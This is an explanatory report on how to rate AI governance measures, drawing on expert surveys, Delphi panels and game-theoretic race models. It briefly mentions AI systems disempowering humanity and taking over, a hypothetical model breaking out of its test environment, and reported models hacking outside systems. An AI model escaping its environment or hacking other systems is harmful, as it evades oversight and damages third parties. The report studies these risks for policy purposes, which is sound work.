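# Which AI governance measures reduce risk and which make it worse

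## What does it mean to rate an AI governance measure?

AI governance covers the rules, agreements, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. A governance measure is one of these, such as a law that requires testing, a treaty, or a company's promise about what it will and will not release. Most of the debate is about frontier developers, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) that build the most capable general-purpose models, and about a small class of very bad outcomes. Rating a measure means judging how much more or less likely it makes those outcomes.

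*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 distinct measures from 13 documents that governments, standards bodies and research groups had published since 2023, and sorted them into 23 types. Those types mostly describe things an organisation does with its own AI, such as guarding a model's files against theft or releasing it in stages. None of them covers chip export controls, treaties or government-run AI projects, which are among the most disputed measures, so this report needs a broader list.

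### The main families of measures

- Testing and audits: someone examines a model for dangerous abilities, or checks a developer's practices. An audit is a check by people outside the team responsible. Scribner (2026), in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, describes a voluntary US scheme that can give the federal government up to 30 days of early access to a new model.
- Incident reporting: developers tell a regulator, or each other, about failures and near-misses. If a model broke out of its test environment and into another company's servers, its developer would have to report the break-in within a set number of days.
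- Company commitments: a developer publishes a safety policy and promises to follow it, for instance never to release a model that could help build a biological weapon until certain safeguards work.
- Binding law and licensing: a legislature sets rules and attaches penalties. Under a licensing law, a developer would need a permit before training a model above a certain size.
- Liability: courts make a developer pay for harm that its model causes. A hospital that lost its records to an AI-run cyberattack could sue, and the prospect of that bill gives the developer (and its insurer) a reason to be careful beforehand.
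- Slowdowns and pauses: developers hold capability back so that safety work can keep up, for example by agreeing to train nothing larger than today's models for a year.
- Export controls: a government stops companies from selling certain technology abroad. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and its *AI Action Plan* lists stronger enforcement of such controls among its aims.
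- National projects: a state directs the building of frontier AI itself, say by merging several companies' work into one guarded programme.
- International agreements: states bind one another. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a plan for an agency on the pattern of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would inspect data centres.
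- Limits on open weights: an open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A rule might forbid developers to publish the parameters of any model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen.

The families of measures overlap. Outside testing can be voluntary, required by law or part of a treaty, and it may work in one form and fail in another. People also use the same term for different measures. Saeri and colleagues found that "red teaming" (roughly, attacking a system to find its weak points) is used for different actions by different actors. Similarly, two experts who both rate "audits" highly may have different kinds of audit in mind.

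### Four risks that can move in opposite directions

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) names four catastrophes that any AI strategy should avoid. Loss of control means AI systems disempower humanity while pursuing goals that people do not share. Misuse means malicious or careless people do catastrophic harm with AI, for example with a biological weapon. War means AI-related conflict between great powers. Lock-in means a harmful state of affairs becomes permanent, such as a stable global dictatorship. The obvious route to lock-in is the concentration of power in one government, company or faction.

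Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and favour an eventual worldwide halt to frontier development. They compared that halt with three other paths. "Light touch" is roughly the present arrangement, in which private companies compete and governments mostly don't intervene. In a "US national project", the American government races to build AI much smarter than human experts before any other country does. Under "threat of sabotage", great powers keep one another's AI weak by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far. On the halt path, states first build an "off switch", the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and at some point use it. Their ratings follow.

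| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

Moving from light touch to a national project cuts the risk of misuse from high to low, because one guarded programme gives terrorists fewer chances to get hold of a powerful model than several competing companies do. The risk of war rises, since other states have reason to fear a project whose purpose is a decisive lead over them. The risk of lock-in also rises, because whoever runs the project could end up with power that nobody can check. The risk of loss of control is high in both cases.

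Whether that trade is worth making depends on how much weight each column gets, and the table includes no weights. A reader who thinks terrorism is the main danger could accept every rating and still prefer the national project, which Barnett and Scher call reckless.

The ratings are also the judgements of two people, Barnett and Scher, and are based mainly on the general description of each path. The low risk ratings for a halt therefore assume that the halt holds. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" as a separate drawback, so the risk ratings don't include that difficulty. If they rated the attempt to halt, including the chance that it collapses halfway, the risk would probably be worse than "low".

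### What a rating has to specify

The claim that a measure reduces risk is incomplete without a baseline for comparison, a specific risk and an assumption about how everyone else will respond.

The right baseline for rating a measure is what would have happened without it, which evaluators call the counterfactual. The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), a guide to evaluating public policy, uses the counterfactual to work out how much of an observed change a policy caused. A before-and-after comparison would mislead badly with AI, because the technology changes so much from year to year. Suppose a safety law takes effect and serious incidents double the following year. The law may still have helped, if incidents would otherwise have tripled. A pledge can also look effective even if the companies that signed it would have run the same tests anyway.

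A measure's rating can depend on the baseline it is compared with. The national project in the table greatly reduces misuse compared with light touch. But compared with threat of sabotage, where misuse is already low, it brings no improvement. The risk of war stays high, and loss of control and lock-in get worse.

Arguments about open weights also depend on the baseline. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the benefits of open models at the frontier currently "likely outweigh their marginal risks", though this could change with later models. Marginal risk is only the danger that an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models, older open models and a search engine, so it can change even if the model does not.

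Many proposals leave out the risk they are meant to reduce. Of the 13 documents that Saeri and colleagues searched, seven explicitly connect their measures to particular risks, two do so implicitly and four do not. A reader of those four has to guess whether a measure is meant to stop terrorists, prevent a war or keep control of the AI.

The assumption about responses is the most likely to reverse a rating. In an invented example, two developers each have a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, or about 8 per cent between them. A new rule applies only to the first developer and halves its risk to 2 per cent.

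- If the second developer carries on as before, the total falls to about 6 per cent.
- If the second developer sees a chance to take the lead, cuts its testing and raises its own risk to 6 per cent, the total is back at 8.
- If its risk climbs to 7 per cent, the total is 9, and the world would have been safer without the rule.
- If customers start to expect the same care from both companies and the second developer's risk drops to 3 per cent, the total is 5.

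The rule and its direct effect are the same in all four cases, so anyone who rates the rule by looking only at the developer it binds will give it the same good rating each time.

### Ineffective and counterproductive

A measure is ineffective if it leaves total risk about where it would have been anyway (the second case above), and counterproductive if it raises total risk (the third). Critics often shift between these two charges, but calling a measure counterproductive is a much stronger claim.

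*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes contracts that would put AI laboratories under outside supervision, but concedes that a laboratory ordered to stop could withdraw from the contract, restructure itself, or move the work to a jurisdiction the contract does not reach. The contract would then have achieved little with the companies that most needed it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes the stronger charge that restricting access to AI models may undermine the safety the restriction is meant to protect.

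Ineffective and counterproductive measures also need different remedies. An ineffective measure may only need legal force, so *Who Can Say No?* proposes licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions set out in statute. Strengthening a counterproductive measure does more damage. If a ban in one country drives researchers to another country with no safety rules, stricter enforcement drives out more of them.

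Some standard terms make it hard to describe measures that backfire. Saeri and colleagues define a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk", so a measure that backfires doesn't count as a mitigation. "Governance measure" is the safer term because it covers anything people intend as protection, whether or not it works.

Claims that a measure will backfire also deserve some suspicion. Opponents of universal suffrage and the welfare state said those reforms would worsen the problems they were meant to solve. Such claims are easy to make because they require only a plausible story about how people will react. Showing that a measure is counterproductive requires evidence that rivals do respond in the predicted way and that their response outweighs the direct benefit.

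A measure's cost is a separate matter from its effect on risk. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) sets out a method that weighs how much harm a policy prevents in simulations run with language models, its cost as judged by experts, and what members of the public want. A rule that delayed a useful medical system by a year would do badly on cost, but that alone would not make it counterproductive in the sense used here, which concerns only the total risk.

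### Where ratings come from

People who rate these measures draw on four kinds of evidence. In expert surveys, researchers ask specialists to score a list of measures or pick the best ones. In formal models, researchers treat developers or states as players with goals and work out mathematically how each would react to a rule. Forecasters estimate the probability of an outcome, ideally both with and without the measure. Finally, there is the historical record of the laws, pledges and controls that governments and companies have tried, and of what their rivals did next.

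There is little evidence of how well many of these measures work, because they are new and some have not been implemented. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities grow quickly while evidence about risks arrives slowly, so policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

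### The policy setting in late 2026

Governments were facing that dilemma by the end of 2026. Scribner reports that in June the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, and that Mythos later came back in a limited form with added safeguards. In July OpenAI and Anthropic backed a call for governments to coordinate a slowdown of risky jumps in capability. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

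The companies pressed ahead despite this. On 29 September, OpenAI launched products that let AI act more independently in everyday life. The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes both events and reports that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord that leaves them largely to police themselves.

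Binding law is patchier. The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary by the research institute BISI on the expert report of the same name. The United States had no mandatory national framework as of September, although Congress was considering several bills, including a permanent ban on superintelligence. Colorado, California, Utah and Texas have passed their own AI laws. In March, Campus Technology's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for AI* (2026) reported that the White House wants a federal framework to supersede such state laws.

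## Which measures do experts rate highest?

Because AI governance measures have so little track record, researchers have asked specialists which ones they favour, and the answers overlap a good deal. Specialists rank risk assessment before release, outside audits and incident reporting near the top, and measures that would have a company hold back for its rivals or show them its models near the bottom. But the surveys are weaker evidence than their percentages suggest, mainly because the questions rarely mention how competitors would react.

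### Surveys from before 2025

Three of the surveys are from 2022 to 2024 and are now out of date. Their respondents had not seen AI models hack into outside systems, as OpenAI's did in 2026.

The oldest of these surveys is *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned from the think tank Rethink Priorities. In October and November 2022, researchers wrote to 229 people they believed knew about "longtermist" AI governance, meaning AI policy work done with the very long-run future in mind, and 107 replied. Respondents gave their views on funding each of 53 "intermediate goals", which are narrower than "reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe" but broader than any one project. Rethink Priorities gives the example of developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines, which would be an intermediate goal in global health. Respondents also described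 their "theory of victory", the overall plan by which humanity might get through the arrival of very powerful AI, and estimated how likely a catastrophe is and when such AI will come.

Rethink Priorities attached a sharing policy to the results, so mostly the survey's design is public. The design has one real strength, which is that it asks people how they feel about money going to a goal. This makes them much more likely to consider whether the effort might do harm than asking whether a practice is a good idea.

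*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) publishes detailed results from a survey of experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Seven researchers ran the survey between 26 April and 8 May 2023, and 51 of the 92 people they invited responded. Each respondent saw up to 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. These labs are companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, which is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Respondents rated each statement from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) or chose "don't know". The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, which leaves at most about 22 seconds per statement.

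They agreed with nearly everything. The average score across all 50 practices was 1.39, and only 4.5 per cent of the 2,285 individual ratings were disagreements. Fifty of the 51 respondents (98 per cent) supported each of these:

- assessing a model's risks before deploying it
- testing it for dangerous capabilities
- commissioning outside audits of it
- restricting how people can use it
- hiring outsiders to attack it (red teaming)

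Reporting accidents and near misses to governments and other labs scored 1.7, also very high.

The three practices at the bottom of the list all concern a company's dealings with its rivals. Notifying other labs before deploying a powerful model scored 0.4 and was the only practice without majority support, with about 42 per cent agreeing. A rule against deploying models much more capable than any existing ones scored 0.6, and letting researchers from other labs examine a model before release scored 0.7.

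The rule against capability jumps also drew the most open disagreement, from six of the 37 people who answered this optional item (16.2 per cent). Nobody asked them for their reasons. They may have feared that a leading company that waits will lose its lead to a less careful one, or thought the rule impossible to apply or badly worded.

*New Survey*, a summary of the same results by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, prints the statements in full, and their wording explains some of the enthusiasm. Respondents were asked whether labs should set "appropriate" safety restrictions and whether they should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. Someone who thinks today's models are already too dangerous can strongly agree with the statement about pausing, and so can someone who expects no such model for twenty years. The researchers suspect that the abstract wording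 raised the scores, but they defend it as a way to find out which ideas have support before anyone works out the details.

Scores also differed by employer.

| Practice | AI companies | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 50 practices | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Let other labs' researchers examine a model before release | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Notify other labs before release | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
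| Notify a government body before release | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Notify people the model will harm | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Company staff supported the measures more strongly overall than the other two groups did, even though the rules would apply to their own employers. One possible reason is that the companies were already doing some of the most popular things on the list, such as red teaming, so supporting these required no change. Company staff were less supportive than the others of telling governments before a release and of pausing when dangerous capabilities are found. They scored pausing at 1.4, against 1.9 for everyone else. However, the differences on single practices are not statistically significant, and with 25 respondents from companies and 13 from each of the other two groups, a few people could have produced them.

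*Towards best practices* is about what companies ought to do. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) gets closer to what would work. Its researchers approached 303 experts, and 76 of them judged 27 measures against four kinds of large-scale risk. The respondents included specialists in critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as well as in AI safety. Three measures won more than 60 per cent agreement for all four risks:

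- reporting safety incidents and sharing security information
- outside audits of models before deployment
- risk assessments before deployment

The same three measures lead for biological weapons and for discrimination, although the two risks have little in common. This is probably because all three give regulators information, which they need whatever the harm is. A ranking across several risks favours such general-purpose measures. A screening rule for companies that make synthetic DNA might do far more against engineered pandemics than an incident database would, but it could still rank low because it does nothing to protect elections.

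The question also required experts to assume a competent regulator, which rules out one of the main ways a measure can fail. Some still mentioned race dynamics and competitive pressure when explaining their answers.

### Two Delphi panels

A one-off questionnaire records what people think before they have heard anyone else's reasons. The Delphi method tries to fix this by asking the same people several times. In each round, panellists give ratings and explain them anonymously. The organisers send everyone the spread of ratings and the explanations, and panellists can then revise their ratings. Anonymity keeps the most senior person from swaying the rest. Repeated rounds clear up disagreements that were only about definitions, so those that remain are more likely to be real. Final agreement doesn't prove the panel is right, since panellists can persuade each other of something false.

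The most pessimistic results come from a panel at RAND, a US research organisation. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports three rounds with 24 US-based experts, held in January and February 2025. The experts considered 11 categories of law and policy that might push developers to make a catastrophe less likely. They found the desirability and feasibility of most categories uncertain, and they were more sceptical about feasibility by the end than at the start.

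Experts rated incentives to find and disclose risks highest, along with voluntary safety standards. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors lowest.

Audits lead the expert ratings in 2023 and 2024, but mandatory audits rank among the least promising measures in 2025. The difference partly reflects what experts were asked. The 2023 statement was that companies should commission audits, and the 2024 question assumed a competent regulator. RAND's 2025 panel was judging legal requirements in the United States, where it thought comprehensive federal action unlikely for the next five to ten years. An expert could want every frontier model audited but still rate mandatory audits as "least promising" because they doubt that Congress will ever require them or would write the requirement well.

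The second Delphi panel, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), was much larger, with 272 experts in 37 countries. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The panel rated 24 risks, and each expert rated only the ones they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to late 2030. Catastrophic meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

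They did this for two scenarios. In the first, governments and organisations carry on as they are, with no new AI safeguards. In the second, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to deal with the risks. The probabilities of catastrophic harm for some of the leading risks were:

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
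| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment (AI pursuing unintended goals) | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 7% |

The panel thought that ordinary, affordable measures would remove about half the danger, but that the remaining danger would still be very large. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent: those in the first three rows of the table, plus environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. No risk fell below 5 per cent. Under many risk management systems, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable. Competitive dynamics had the largest proportional drop in the table, which suggests that these experts think the race can be brought under control.

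The panel's estimates don't show which measures would reduce risk. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the second scenario vague, because figures such as a share of national income might have swayed the answers, and they acknowledge that panellists may have pictured different sets of policies. Two panellists could both answer 7 per cent, one assuming a treaty and the other a few more safety tests. Saeri and colleagues also point out that risks which start high have more room to fall. The scenario's wording nearly guarantees that panellists will predict an improvement, since few people would imagine a pragmatic and cost-effective effort making things worse.

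MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's own summary, concludes that AI needs stronger controls, enforced rules, and international coordination on some risks. Those conclusions may well be right, but they rest on the size of the remaining risk and the panel's view that developers and governments bear most of the responsibility. The panel did not compare enforced rules with voluntary ones.

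### The 2026 poll of AI safety leaders

In February 2026, the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment) polled attendees, 59 of whom agreed to make their answers public. Attendees rated how the field's resources should shift, on a scale from -2 ("much less") to 2 ("much more").

Respondents most clearly wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or group uses AI to seize lasting power. It scored 0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more of it. Work on stopping misaligned AI from taking over scored -0.14, mostly because of people who expected AGI after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned towards wanting more of this work.

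Attendees could also choose up to three of 14 sub-fields to receive significant extra resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research came tenth, with 15 per cent choosing it. One attendee wrote that slowing or pausing AI should have been its own category and deserved "much more".

These scores reflect attendees' views on the value of the next dollar or recruit, so a vital field can score low if it already has plenty of money and people. Some attendees may also have taken the question to be about dividing a fixed budget, while others wanted every field to grow. One critic raised this problem publicly soon after the results appeared.

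The same critic's larger complaint was that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of ideas, pointed them to memos that recommended working on AI-enabled takeover, and then presented the poll as what leaders in the field believe. The critic guessed that the people invited represented about 30 per cent of thinking on the subject. An organiser agreed that the effect was real but thought it was smaller than that, because attendees' own votes had pushed many of those memos up the reading list and many people had probably answered before reading them. Even so, the 0.78 is at most the view of one influential part of the field that month, not of AI safety researchers in general.

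### Who gets asked

The choice of whom to invite also shapes the other surveys, though less visibly. There is no register of AI governance experts from which to draw a random sample, so researchers start with people they know or have read. Schuett and colleagues say their list probably leaned towards experts the team knew. Of the 33 respondents who let them publish their names, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and another three had ties to Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned the Rethink Priorities survey a few months earlier. When surveys draw on such a small community, agreement between them may not be independent confirmation.

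About 55 per cent of the people invited replied in 2023 and about 25 per cent in 2024. For the panel of 272, Saeri and colleagues could trace invitations to 826 people, of whom 163 (20 per cent) took part. Others joined through routes that included a public self-nomination form, although all had to meet a minimum of experience or publications. People who volunteer to spend hours rating AI risks are probably more worried about them than colleagues who don't reply. Saeri and colleagues make the same point, and add that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than do "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events.

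If worried respondents score every measure higher, the scores are too high but the ranking of the measures still holds. The ranking becomes doubtful if respondents also share a theory about what will go wrong. A sample full of company staff, for example, may favour measures that companies can carry out themselves. People in other lines of work have different concerns. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey about AI and national security, 96 per cent of respondents wanted humans rather than AI to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, which is not among the 50 practices in the 2023 survey.

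### What an agreement score leaves out

The questions would be a problem even with a perfect sample, because "Should companies do this?" and "Does this reduce risk?" can have different answers. An expert might want labs to publish their views on the dangers of AGI because the public deserves honesty, but expect this to have no effect on the danger. Another might think a pause would greatly reduce the risk, but vote against it because no company would agree to one.

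Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. On a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", a person who thinks a measure is useless and a person who thinks it is dangerous may tick the same box. If the survey asks whether a measure is effective, the lowest answer may mean only that it is ineffective. Readers therefore mostly can't tell from the results which measures experts consider ineffective and which they consider counterproductive.

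Percentages also don't measure the size of effects. Suppose nine experts out of ten think a measure lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and the tenth thinks it raises the chance by 15 points because a rival would rush ahead. A survey would show 90 per cent agreement that the measure reduces risk, but the average of the ten estimates is a rise of 0.6 points. The tenth expert may well be wrong, but a minister who saw only the 90 per cent would not know there was an argument to look into. It is better to ask for the probability of a specific harm with and without the measure, as forecasters have done for safeguards against AI-assisted biological attacks.

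The largest gap in the survey evidence is how competitors would behave. Nearly all the statements in the 2023 survey refer to "AGI labs" in the plural, so respondents could picture all the companies acting together. A pause that every company observes is very different from a pause at one company while the others carry on, so the score of 1.6 for pausing when dangerous capabilities appear is little guide to a company's board if the company would be pausing alone. The 2024 question about a regulator has the same problem. A competent regulator might hold every domestic company to the same rule, but that rule might not bind companies abroad.

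### Common ground

Experts still agree on some measures across surveys with different samples and questions. Risk assessments and outside audits before deployment are among the highest-rated measures in both the 2023 and 2024 surveys. Incident reporting is also among the highest-rated in 2024 and scored very high in 2023, and RAND's much more sceptical panel put incentives to find and disclose risks in its top two. These measures all uncover information about a model and pass it to someone outside the team that built it. That is a good reason to think they help, though an audit that finds a serious fault lowers the risk only if somebody then fixes the fault or withholds the model.

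The experts agree much less on whether governments should make any of these measures mandatory. In most of their ratings, the 272 panellists placed governments, regulators and standards bodies alongside developers as most responsible for dealing with AI risks, while RAND's 24 experts had little faith in mandatory rules.

Experts also support measures that many AI companies have yet to adopt. In 2023 respondents backed a chief risk officer (1.4) and an internal audit team (1.3) for every lab. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined 12 companies and gave eight of them zero for an executive risk officer and seven of them zero for internal auditing of AI risks. Nearly everyone favours outside audits, but Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that no standardised ones existed to check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks.

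Saeri and colleagues' panel also placed competitive dynamics among the five most severe of its 24 risks, and panellists said that race pressure and first-mover advantage make the worst risks more likely. But the published results include no estimates of whether each measure would reduce or increase this pressure.

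## How can competition undo a safety measure?

Formal models address how rivals would react to a measure, which the expert surveys mostly left out. The basic worry is that a company that takes time to be careful may lose to one that doesn't. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe how a company that delays a release for extra testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. Each company then has a reason to be slightly less careful than its closest rival.

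### A race between two teams

The best-known model of how competition can undo safety measures is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that was published in a journal in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

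A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival does, where e is the team's "enmity", or how much it minds losing to that rival. A disaster gives everyone 0. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by D.

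1. The leader chooses safety s.
2. If the follower accepts defeat, it gets 1 − e provided that the leader's AI works, so its expected payoff is (1 − e)s.
3. To win instead, the follower has to make up the gap by being less safe than the leader. It needs safety just under s − D, and that is also roughly its expected payoff.
4. The follower overtakes if s − D is larger than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

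The leader can therefore afford safety of D/e and no more. If D/e is 1 or above, it can be completely safe.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.5, the follower could win by setting its own safety just under 0.3, for an expected payoff of almost 0.3, compared with 0.25 from losing. At 0.4, the follower expects 0.2 whether it wins or loses, so it gains nothing by overtaking. Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises the leader's safety to 0.8. Keeping the lead at 0.2 but raising enmity to 1 lowers the leader's safety to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster to 80 per cent.

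Both teams in this model know about the danger and care about it. The leader would much rather be safe, but any extra caution would let a less cautious team win the race.

### Rules, leads and enmity

Armstrong and colleagues do not analyse safety rules, but it is easy to add one to their model. Suppose that in the same race, where the chance of disaster is 60 per cent, a regulator requires only the leader to have safety of at least 0.5. The rule makes the leader safer, but the follower now overtakes with safety just under 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to about 70 per cent.

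If the same rule binds both teams, the follower can't set its safety level below 0.5. The leader can then win with a safety level as high as about 0.7, so the chance of disaster falls to about 30 per cent. This is the main argument for common rules, and it holds even if companies aren't reckless.

However, a stricter rule for the leader alone isn't always worse than a mild one. If the leader had to be perfectly safe, the follower would have little need to hurry and could win with safety of almost 0.8, so the risk would be about 20 per cent. This favourable result would disappear if a third team were close behind the follower.

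More generally, anything that narrows the lead makes the leader less safe. Spies who steal its model and pass it to the follower would do this, as would a delay that applies only to the leader. Raising the stakes does the same by increasing enmity, for instance if each side comes to believe that the loser will be at the winner's mercy. Some measures could push in both directions. Export controls on chips might widen a lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, in which case safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.33. (These are invented numbers. The point is that a bigger lead doesn't guarantee more safety if the way of getting it makes the rival more hostile.)

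### Sharing the winner's gains

Losing the AI race hurts a company less if the winner shares its gains. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to donate a significant part of any profits too large to earn without a fundamental, economically transformative breakthrough in AI. The proposal was mainly meant to spread the benefits of AI, but *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds it to the race model and finds that it could also make the race safer.

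Suppose the winner gives a share t of its prize to good causes. Let m be how much the companies mind this, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Enmity then shrinks to (1 − t)/(1 − tm) of its original level.

In the race above, suppose the companies mind donating only a little (m = 0.2). Pledging half the windfall cuts enmity from 0.5 to about 0.28 and raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.72. Pledging about 65 per cent is enough for complete safety, and it raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.87, counting the value it places on the donations. Instead of a 40 per cent chance of keeping everything, the leader is certain to keep about a third, and the rest goes to causes it mostly likes.

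Bova and colleagues also find that companies have more reason to join as the race becomes more dangerous. But a company's rivals may not believe its pledge, because a company with such powerful AI might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The pledge won't reduce enmity if nobody believes it. The scheme also needs every competitor to join, so Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only once all of them have signed.

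The companies' actual proposals are much smaller. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund if stockholders approve (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly already suggested that leading AI companies each give US sovereign funds a 5 per cent stake (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Giving shares is different from pledging a windfall, but even if every competitor pledged 5 per cent of its windfall, safety in the example would rise only from 0.40 to 0.42. Such plans may be worthwhile for other reasons, but they would barely affect the race.

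### More competitors, more danger

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams always increases the danger when the teams know each other's capabilities. With more teams, the second-best team is likely to be closer to the best, so the typical lead is smaller. If enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formula gives an average chance of disaster of 67 per cent for two teams, 75 per cent for three and 83 per cent for five.

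There is an exception. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners, extra teams can reduce the danger. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. (What teams know about their rivals' progress also has effects of its own, and more knowledge often makes the race more dangerous.)

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result from a different starting point. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects that the race will leave it worse off on average. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Competition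 may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago article on the paper, offers this as a reason why company leaders warn about AI and ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology.

The effect of limiting compute depends on the same threshold. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AI. In a market with few firms, it also lowers the chance of catastrophe because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but in a crowded market it raises that chance. Restricting compute could therefore make catastrophe more likely when there are few firms.

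Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers as the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams, but their model includes only one kind of disaster. It leaves out war and lock-in, and Barnett and Scher rated a national project, which might merge several companies' work, as high-risk for both.

### How fast would racing labs go?

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their level of safety once and the race has no duration. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a race over time, during the "takeoff" between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs divides its compute between serving customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models stronger. Gan fixes safety research at 5 per cent of compute and lets each lab choose how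 much goes to capability research.

Danger rises with capability, but accumulated safety knowledge reduces it. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. A lab that slows down knows more about safety when it reaches each stage, although it also spends longer there.

Two forces make the labs go faster than would be good for them as a group. One is the prize for commercial leadership. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning it, compared with one in three if all three were level. The other is what Gan calls the "hazard externality". A catastrophe at any lab would wipe out all three, but each lab counts only its own loss when deciding whether to speed up. Something similar already happens with smaller harms, such as AI-made intimate images, an example from Bengio and colleagues in which the harm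 to victims doesn't show up in the developer's accounts.

Gan then asks how much danger another month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. If the labs decide together, they only need to make up for getting their money later, which Gan sets at r = 0.25 per cent a month. For a lab that is racing, the hurdle is

Nr + k(N − 1)p

where N is the number of labs, k is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early (0.075 per month) and p is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain (0.5). With three labs, that makes 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month. A racing lab therefore turns down any delay that removes less than 33 times the danger that would persuade the labs as a group. (The unit is cumulative hazard, not percentage points of probability. A 75 per cent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 139 per cent.)

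| Case | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
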